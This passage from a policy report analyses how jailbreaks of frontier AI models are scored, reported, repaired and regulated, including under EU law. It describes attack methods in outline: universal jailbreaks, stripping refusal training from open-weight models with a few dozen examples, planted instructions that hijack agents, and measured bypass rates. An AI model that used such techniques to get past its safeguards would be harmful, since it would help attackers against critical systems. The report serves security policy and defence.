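CNAS does not say how to combine its four judgements into one grade. Anthropic adds them, which can rank a trivial jailbreak above a dangerous one. If each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 and a 4 on the other three criteria totals 13. Another that gives experts powerful help with many kinds of attack, but is very hard to find and use, totals only 8. The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores, which should prevent this misranking.

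Both industry scales measure capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

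This moving comparison makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be awkward in a law. A developer might ignore a serious jailbreak for six months and then have its grade fall to zero because a competitor had released an equally capable model with poor safeguards. A statute that used such a scale would have to make the comparison as of the date of the report.

Experience with CVSS also suggests caution about basing deadlines on one number. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. For a jailbreak, the missing information would include what the model is connected to. The same technique may only produce an embarrassing answer from a customer-service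 chatbot, but could shut a company down if used on an agent with access to its servers. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft likewise recommends judging an incident by its consequences and not by the technique alone.

Another problem is that the companies being graded wrote both industry scales. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes this complaint about Anthropic but agrees that the Amazon jailbreak was minor. Resilient Cyber would prefer a scale written by an outside body such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The Resilient Cyber article's author is a founding member of that project, so this recommendation also comes from an interested party.

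### Scoring the Amazon finding

The CJS criteria help show what Anthropic and the administration disagreed about in June. The scores below are inferred from what each side said about the Amazon finding, again assuming that each criterion runs from 0 to 4.

| Criterion | Anthropic's view | The administration's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models found the same flaws | 4, because the technique gave access to Mythos-level hacking |
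| Breadth | 1, because it found several flaws but unlocked one kind of task | 3, because it got past the barrier around a whole set of abilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | 2, because the requests were simple but people did some of the work | 3, because the requests were simple |
| Discoverability | 3, because others could find it without much trouble | 4, because several companies had reportedly broken the safeguards |
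| Result | CJS-0, since grading stops at the first criterion | 14 out of 16, at or near critical |

Most of these scores differ by a point or two, and reasonable graders could disagree about them. But the two sides' scores for capability gain are at opposite ends of the scale. A zero on that criterion ends the grading, so Anthropic could concede every point on the other three and still record the finding as informational.

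Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not establish how well the technique would work on harder code. On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak gets the top score if it lets a model perform about as well as it would without safeguards. Testers could apply that standard to harder code by giving the same difficult, unfamiliar programs to Fable 5 under the jailbreak, to Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, and to a weaker public model.

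The administration's score would be close to right if the jailbroken Fable 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and much better than the weaker model, and Anthropic's score would be close to right if the jailbroken Fable 5 did no better than the weaker model. OpenAI had made part of this comparison for GPT-5.6 by measuring its hacking performance with and without a jailbreak.

The same disagreement would fall under "unlocks" in CNAS's criteria. CNAS's depth criterion would also usefully test whether the technique worked throughout a long agentic task. If it worked for only one answer at a time, the attacker would still have to plan and direct the whole operation.

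Anthropic's rules let a grader raise a jailbreak's grade if it exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. Moussouris had argued for leaving the model alone because the behaviour could not really be fixed, but on Anthropic's scale that could be a reason to treat the jailbreak as more serious.

### Fixing, checking and publishing

After grading, the developer decides what to fix and how quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which tests models for several companies before release, has no guarantee that a developer will act on a finding. Developers listen, but they dispute how severe the findings are and set their own timetables.

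Anthropic has promised to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic set no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks in that announcement, so its promise would not have settled how quickly it should have fixed the Amazon jailbreak.

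Someone other than the developer should check the repair, as CAISI did for Fable 5. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI verified that the repair blocked Amazon's technique over 99 percent of the time. Anthropic's announcement relays only CAISI's general praise for the safeguards, which CAISI could have given without measuring how often the technique still worked.

Developers publish little about what happens after someone reports a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks, which helps one company fix a flaw that another has discovered. But outsiders cannot see how much the members share. Without the date of each report and each repair, a regulator can't tell which companies are slow to make repairs.

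### Government testers

Governments can look for jailbreaks themselves and leave developers to patch them, as UK AISI and CAISI do. American officials have been reluctant to search on a large scale. Myle's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* relays a Washington Examiner report that, during the Fable 5 talks, officials wanted Anthropic to test its own models, patch any jailbreaks and report them to the government. The officials said they could not staff a permanent search for jailbreaks across every commercial product.

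They have a point about who should pay. Developers profit from their models, and expert testing is expensive. When UK AISI spent several rounds attacking GPT-5.6, British taxpayers paid for the work and OpenAI got a list of weaknesses to repair. A developer that expects free government testing may also do less of its own.

Developers' own tests are not enough, though. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's long search. Not all testing needs scarce experts. FAR.AI's search cost somewhat more than $14,200 for each model that withstood it, so running the same search on four such models would cost roughly $60,000. Even if salaries made the total several times higher, a government could easily afford to test every frontier model against known techniques. The shortage of experts is a much stronger objection to open-ended expert attacks, which a government could reserve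 for the most capable models.

Governments could answer the complaint about subsidies by charging developers for tests, as drug regulators charge companies to review new medicines. Anthropic has offered something similar, promising computing power and staff for government testing. A compulsory fee would be safer, because a testing body that depends on a developer's generosity may hesitate to embarrass that developer.

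CNAS proposes a more limited job for government, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would respond to jailbreaks that other people find. They would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and decide what the public should know. They would also meet developers monthly to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Under this process, officials in June would have tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 before deciding what to do about Fable 5. The process would need far fewer people than a permanent search, but it would miss any jailbreak that nobody reported.

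### Ordering a repair

A government could instead order a developer to fix a jailbreak by a certain date. The June export order required a licence but set no deadline or standard for a repair. European law comes closer because it requires security updates.

Such an order would have to define an acceptable repair, because no developer could meet a demand that its model be impossible to jailbreak. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which shut down Fable 5 the same month. The proof concerns guardrails in general, so it would not excuse a developer for leaving a known technique unblocked.

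A workable order would name the technique, include its close variants, set the share of attempts the developer must block, and have an independent tester measure the result. The required share depends on how often an attacker can try, so the order might also require the developer to suspend accounts that keep trying.

It could also set two deadlines, a short one for a broad block and a longer one for making it more precise, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. With only the short deadline, developers would tend to keep the broad block, even though it also affects legitimate users.

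CNAS wants the response to a jailbreak to match its severity, ranging from patching that one jailbreak, to making wider corrections and adding identity checks, to withdrawing the model. The severity grade would determine how much time and money a developer had to spend on the repair. Developers already have an incentive to assign low grades because a serious jailbreak is bad publicity, and the incentive would be much stronger if a high grade triggered a legal deadline. Someone other than the developer would have to assign the grade, or at least hear appeals against it.

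### Patching what attackers would hit

Governments can also patch the software that a jailbroken model would help someone attack. A patch works whether the attacker uses a model with safeguards, a model without them, or no AI at all. It can also make a jailbreak less serious, because finding a flaw is of little use once the owners have fixed it.

A government has the most control over its own computers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems. A 2019 directive gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. According to Resilient Cyber, a newer directive, BOD 26-04, has replaced deadlines based on CVSS severity scores with a decision method that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

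AI may make even a 15-day deadline too long. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. A model that speeds up this work shortens the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. CISA's directives also don't bind private companies, state governments or most hospitals, so a faster federal deadline would leave them just as exposed.

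President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides a way to reach more of these systems. Section 2(d) establishes an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has promised to join. The clearinghouse deals with software flaws, which are different from jailbreaks, but there is some sense in linking the two. If a jailbroken model finds a serious flaw in a hospital's record system, the model's developer needs to know about the jailbreak and the record system's maker needs to know about the flaw.

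After a clearinghouse collects a vulnerability, someone has to write a patch and each owner has to install it. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers can fix them, the clearinghouse could end up with a long list of unpatched vulnerabilities, which would be extremely valuable to a spy. The useful measures of its work would be how many flaws owners had repaired and how long the repairs took.

The US government has occasionally intervened directly on private computers. In early 2021 hackers exploited unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers, and left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder return. Microsoft issued patches in March, but these did not remove web shells already installed. In April the Justice Department announced that a federal court in Texas had authorised the FBI to copy and delete web shells from hundreds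 of computers in the United States. The FBI did this without asking the owners and tried to notify them afterwards.

That operation is a precedent for removing what intruders leave behind, but not for compulsory patching. The FBI did not install Microsoft's patches or search for other malware, so any unpatched server stayed vulnerable until its owner acted. Deleting one known malicious file is also unlikely to disrupt a business, whereas a patch can break other software. If AI led to a wave of break-ins, officials could seek a similar warrant to remove the intruders' files, but they would need a much stronger justification, and probably new legislation, to change the victims' own software.

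Project Glasswing uses Mythos 5 to find flaws, which members can then fix on their own computers without a government agency accessing them, although the government has influenced who takes part.

Access is the programme's main limitation. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It also blocks exploit development and penetration testing until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. A large bank in Glasswing can therefore look for such flaws with the best available tool, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program cannot. The government could help by vetting more of these maintainers or by searching their code for flaws on their behalf. The June order instead cut off Glasswing members.

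Patching software does not protect against a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons, because there is no program to repair. The nearest equivalent is to make the later steps toward a weapon harder, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. For biology, a government has to rely more on the model's own safeguards, so it has a stronger reason to test them and order repairs.

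### Who should run a clearinghouse for jailbreaks

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built to address the problems in their survey, is the most modest of the proposals. A person fills in one form with six required fields and can send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The form collects details that developers need but often don't receive, such as the model's version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. The project's partners include CERT/CC, and its designers consulted staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

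FLARE-AI makes it easier to report a jailbreak, but nobody has to respond. If Barton-Cooper had been able to use it in October 2025, SpaceXAI could still have ignored him, but CERT/CC would have had a dated copy of his report. In ordinary software, a coordinator can then put pressure on a slow company by publishing the flaw when the embargo ends.

That pressure works less well for jailbreaks. People who learn of a software flaw can install a patch or switch off the affected program. Users of a closed model cannot repair it, and the victims of a jailbreak may not be users, so publishing the technique would mainly help attackers. A coordinator could instead publish only that a jailbreak exists, how serious it is and how long the developer has known about it, which would embarrass the developer without revealing the technique.

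Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them on a common scale with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help the researcher to publish and would pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how often people jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take.

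This organisation would depend on developers for money and cooperation, and it could not compel a company that refused to join. CNAS's alternative, in which CAISI and the NSA handle reports, would have more authority and could draw on classified information, but it might receive fewer reports. The NSA exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so foreign researchers in particular might doubt that it would put repairs first. After June, a developer or its business partners would also hesitate to report a jailbreak to the government that had shut down Fable 5.

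An independent body therefore seems the better choice for receiving and grading reports, provided that the government hears about serious ones immediately and has the legal power to order a repair. The body would need strict security, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target. To limit the risk, it could delete each technique once the affected developers had fixed the flaw, but keep the dates and grades permanently. A regulator could use those records to penalise slow repairs without relying on the developer's account of when it learned of a flaw.

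## Open-weight models, which cannot be patched or recalled

A repair order works only if the developer still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the parameters, so most remedies for a closed model no longer apply. Several of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which a Western regulator would struggle to fine.

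### What the developer can no longer do

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by changing a classifier on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own or rented computers and can leave out the classifiers. The developer cannot monitor what they do or close their account. The download includes the model's refusal training, but users can remove it with further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AISI finding that this can be done in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

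The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it, and the people most likely to keep the version that can be jailbroken are the ones the developer wants to stop. People who ignore a patch for ordinary software mostly endanger themselves.

Withdrawing the model doesn't help much either. *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) gives the example of GPT-4Chan, which its creator trained to produce hate speech. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, eventually took it down, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times and copies remained available elsewhere.

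Users also benefit from the developer's loss of control. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. A business running a downloaded model in June 2026 would have kept its access during the 18 days when Fable 5's customers lost theirs.

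Prompt injection is a partial exception, because the developer of an open-weight model can later release a version that resists it better, and honest users have good reason to install that version.

### How well the safeguards hold

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

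The comparison was partly between developers, not just between open and closed models, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight. The announcement also had a political purpose, and quotes Lutnick as saying the report proved that "American AI dominates". CAISI has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. These aims are a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* provides some. It reports success rates of 98 to 100 percent for three kinds of attack on the later DeepSeek V4-Pro, with almost no loss of ability. FAR.AI attacked the version on DeepSeek's own servers, where the company could have added classifiers.

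Later Chinese models have done better on some tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from the Beijing company Z.ai on 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, first without jailbreaks and then with the most effective of 30 public ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it.

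The same model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits over as many as 300 messages. The tasks were not framed as openly malicious, so its refusals seem to have depended on how a request sounded. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

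The safeguards of two newer models do little to prevent offensive cyber work. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular also saw no refusals in its own offensive tests of GLM-5.3.

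All these figures come from attacks through prompts. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. A regulator that wants to know how a criminal could use an open-weight model should test it with the refusals removed.

### Training that survives tampering

Some researchers try to train models whose safeguards survive retraining. Gomes reports that UK AISI judged such techniques insufficient in 2025. In July 2026 UK AISI still wrote that "no current approach guarantees safety", although it thought several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination.

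Harris proposed in 2023 that removing a model's safety features should not be much cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. He put the cost of training a highly capable model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A safeguard that someone can remove in minutes falls far short of that standard. A law could set a lower bar, such as a month of skilled work, but if one person did that work and shared the altered model, nobody else would need to repeat it.

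Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so attackers have less to unlock. This seems more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer could omit papers on making viruses more dangerous and still have a useful model, but a model that is good at writing and debugging software already has many of the skills a hacker needs.

### How far open models trail closed ones

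In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks of varying difficulty and on simulated networks where they had to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

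Other estimates vary with the model and the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses GLM-5.3, released in August, using a cyber index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The Straits Times reports that NIST estimated a shorter lag for the same model.

| Estimate from | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
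| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Whole simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | About 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General capability | About 8 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | About 4 |

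UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump in hacking ability made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. In July it looked as though they might take a while. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the top American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete UK AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts, though the simulated network had no active defenders.

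GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On those measures, an open-weight model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

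GLM-5.3 still trailed newer closed models on long attacks. Irregular found that it completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Open-weight models may not lag on simpler work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November trial by a security firm in which GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in web applications. The models ran inside the firm's own attack software, so the result may partly reflect how well each model worked with that software.

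The lag is probably shorter in practice than these figures. CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers switched off, but the public versions of closed models have them on, so a criminal may find a somewhat weaker open-weight model more useful. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the comparable Claude models.

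### What a few months are worth

Safeguards on a closed model can keep a hacking ability scarce only until an open-weight model offers the same ability. Suppose that takes *L* days from the closed model's release. If someone finds a jailbreak on day *t* and the developer takes *r* days to repair it, the repair keeps the ability scarce for at most

*L* − *t* − *r* days.

With UK AISI's range, *L* is roughly 120 to 210 days. If someone finds a jailbreak on day 30 and the developer fixes it in a month, the fix helps for 60 to 150 days. If someone finds it on day 90, a fix that takes a month helps for 0 to 90 days, and one that takes three days helps for 27 to 117. The one-month deadline that Clymer and colleagues suggest could take up to a quarter of this period. Enforcing a fine would take even longer. By the time a court upheld it, anyone could probably download a model with the ability in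 question, though the fine might still make the developer more careful with its next model.

Each new closed model starts another such period, so safeguards remain useful as long as closed models keep their lead. Their usefulness depends on what defenders do with the time. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable model became freely available, but this figure doesn't show how many were fixed.

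If it takes a month to find and confirm a flaw, a month to write and test a patch, and a month for owners to install it, a well-run organisation could finish within a four-month lag. A hospital that can't easily take its equipment offline probably could not, and a disclosure embargo of a few months would by itself use up most of the time. Delays in giving defenders access use up time too. The June order deprived Glasswing's members of Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, or 7 to 12 percent of a period of 120 to 210 days.

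This may not apply to biology, because UK AISI tested only cyber capabilities. General scientific knowledge may be more common among models than hacking ability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mythos Preview 92.9 percent. But such questions don't test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If open-weight models catch up in biology, extra months will help less than in cybersecurity, because there is no software to patch.

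### Should the law exempt open-weight models?

A law that penalised insecurity as such would fall hardest on open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards. But it might not reach the developers of the most capable ones. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, is based in Beijing, and even if a Western government managed to fine the company, it could not recall the model. If the law exempted open-weight models, only developers that can patch their models would face penalties, and a company might publish a model's weights to escape the duty to repair it.

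Harris, a former Meta employee, argued early on against exempting open-weight models, when the European Union was considering doing so. He argued that they are the best choice for nearly any bad actor because nobody can monitor them, limit their use or fix them. He wanted governments to license powerful models, block releases that failed safety tests, and hold developers liable for foreseeable misuse. Almost all his proposed rules would also apply to closed models, and he did not think it unfair that closed developers would find them easier to follow.

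He did not want to restrict every open model, but one of his suggested criteria for a high-risk model was a training cost above $100,000, which would have covered many models far too weak to worry about. He was also writing when Meta's Llama 2 was the best-known open-weight model. American rules could have governed its release, but they have much less effect on a Chinese company that can put its weights online from anywhere.

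Gomes argues that restricting access can backfire. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud regions with specialised AI chips. For the rest, a downloaded model is one of the few alternatives to depending on a foreign provider. If governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to unofficial channels or to suppliers outside Western regulation, with less oversight. The Fable 5 dispute supports part of this argument, since Anthropic reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

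Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips, but that is a different problem, because the chips already exist when smugglers move them. A model whose weights the developer never publishes can leak only if someone steals it. Gomes correctly notes that closed models are also vulnerable to retraining when developers offer it as a service, but the developer can inspect the training data, close the account or stop offering the service. His main remedy is to build checks into the chips that run the models, which would not affect chips people already own.

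Neither side's argument justifies the same rule for every open release. Publishing a model that is no better than one already available gives attackers little extra help, so penalising it would mostly hurt honest users. The first release at a new level of hacking ability is much more dangerous. A law could require the developer to test such a model before release with its refusals removed, and penalise a developer that skipped the test or ignored the result. Repair deadlines would apply only to versions a company runs on its own servers, including open-weight models it hosts for customers. These rules would remove the incentive to publish weights to avoid pre-release duties, but they would not reach a foreign developer with no business in the country.

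Z.ai took a small step of this kind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks gives defenders little time. If Z.ai had offered the model only on its own servers for three months, a four-month lag would have grown to seven months, unless another developer had published an equally capable model first.

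## European law: fines, product liability and security updates

Three European Union laws could make a developer pay for leaving a jailbreak unfixed. The AI Act allows the European Commission (the EU's executive) to fine developers of general-purpose models. The revised Product Liability Directive allows injured people to claim damages. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to report and fix security flaws.

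A hypothetical case helps compare them. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion releases a closed model in the EU in January 2027. Some weeks later, on day 0, a researcher reports a universal jailbreak for cyber requests. The developer takes 60 days to fix it. On day 40, a criminal uses the jailbreak to encrypt a hospital's records, and a patient's condition worsens because her treatment is delayed.

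The release date matters because these laws take effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed some of the AI Act's dates through the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The regulation postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes software for screening job applicants, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026. It also amended the EU's civil aviation and machinery rules, but not the Product Liability Directive or the Cyber Resilience Act.

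### Duties under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such a risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
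- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on, for example against theft of its parameters.

The duties continue after release. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, developers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks.

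The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these general duties into ten commitments on safety and security. The Code is voluntary. Following it is a recognised way for a developer to demonstrate compliance, though not conclusive proof. A developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

If the developer in the example has signed the Code, it must carry out a full risk assessment before release and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around its safeguards. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code lists jailbreaking as an example. The developer must explain all this in a report to the AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

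On day 0 the developer has to reconsider that reasoning. If the jailbreak materially undermines it, the developer must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The Code sets no deadline for the repair, but it allows a developer to keep offering a model only while the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, assess the risk again and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that the model can stay online.

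The researcher has some protection if she is one of the independent evaluators given access under the Code. The developer may not retaliate against her and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. That period would end on about day 42, more than two weeks before the repair. The Code allows a longer delay if publication would materially increase the systemic risk, as publishing a working universal jailbreak probably would. Even so, these terms are better for researchers than the permanent secrecy in some bounty programmes.

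The attack on day 40 starts a stricter timetable. The table assumes that the developer learns of its model's involvement on the same day.

| What the model's involvement led to | Time for the first report | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Day 42 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Day 45 |
| Death | 10 days | Day 50 |
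| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Day 55 |

The hospital attack is at least a serious breach, so the developer must report it by day 45. The report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response, but it can leave out the root-cause analysis, which covers how the attacker got past the safeguards. The developer must provide that analysis as information becomes available, in updates at least every four weeks, or in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the repair on day 60 resolves the incident, no interim update is due, and the AI Office might not receive a full account of the jailbreak until day 120.

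The reporting period also starts only when the developer becomes aware of the connection, or has reason to suspect it. In the Mexican case, Anthropic seems to have taken weeks to reach that point. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report much later than a careful one without missing a deadline, although the poor monitoring might breach the Code.

### Why a jailbreak alone is not clearly a breach

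Article 55 doesn't require a model that nobody can jailbreak, and the Code's phrase "sufficiently robust" allows for some successful attacks. The required safety margin would make little sense if every circumvention were a violation.

The jailbreak also has to matter on a European scale. A narrow jailbreak that lets a model find bugs other models can find, which is how Anthropic described the Amazon technique, would hardly create a systemic risk. A universal jailbreak for a model that can attack well-defended networks might create one. The Code lists large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk, including those that a model makes much easier to carry out.

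In the example, the Commission would therefore have a weak case if it relied only on the researcher's discovery. Its case would be much stronger if the developer had skipped adversarial testing, released the model despite alarming test results or given the AI Office a misleading report. The developer's conduct during the 60 days could also be a breach. If the developer blocked a broad range of hacking requests on day 3 and spent the remaining time reducing false positives, it could argue that the risk had stayed acceptable. If it concluded that the jailbreak was dangerous but left the model unchanged until day 60, it would have broken the rule against offering a model whose risk is unacceptable.

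Departing from the Code doesn't automatically breach Article 55, because the Code isn't law. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed to mitigate a systemic risk and had no adequate alternative to the Code's measures. It would not have to show that anyone was hurt, so the AI Act could apply to a near miss.

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer and evaluate its model. Under *Article 93*, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there legally binding.

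These are requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* limits the fine to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example, with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion. The 3 percent figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover. The law firm Freshfields interprets turnover as that of the whole corporate group, which would prevent a company from lowering the limit by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

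The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement. When setting the amount, it must consider the infringement's nature, gravity and duration, and any commitments the developer made under the Code. The fine for a first offence lasting a few weeks would probably be far below €1.5 billion.

The procedure is very different from that in the Fable 5 affair. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For withdrawals, the Act applies a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, with an exception for urgent cases. Officials who believed an attack was imminent could still act within hours, but they would have to defend the urgency afterwards.

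None of the money from a fine goes to the patient. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so she can rely only on product liability law and whatever her national law offers.

### Would the patient have a product liability claim?

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and its preamble extends this to AI systems and to software that people use over the internet. A hosted chatbot is therefore a product, and its developer is the manufacturer. The directive normally would not cover Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026, even for harm the model causes in 2027.

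The patient can sue even though she never used the model, because the directive protects any natural person harmed by a defective product. She has to prove the harm, the defect and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety, and whether the manufacturer still controls the product. A smart lock that a thief opens through a security flaw is an easy case. A jailbroken model is harder to judge, because it did what its user, the criminal, wanted. The developer would compare it with a kitchen knife, which does not become defective when someone uses it in a stabbing.

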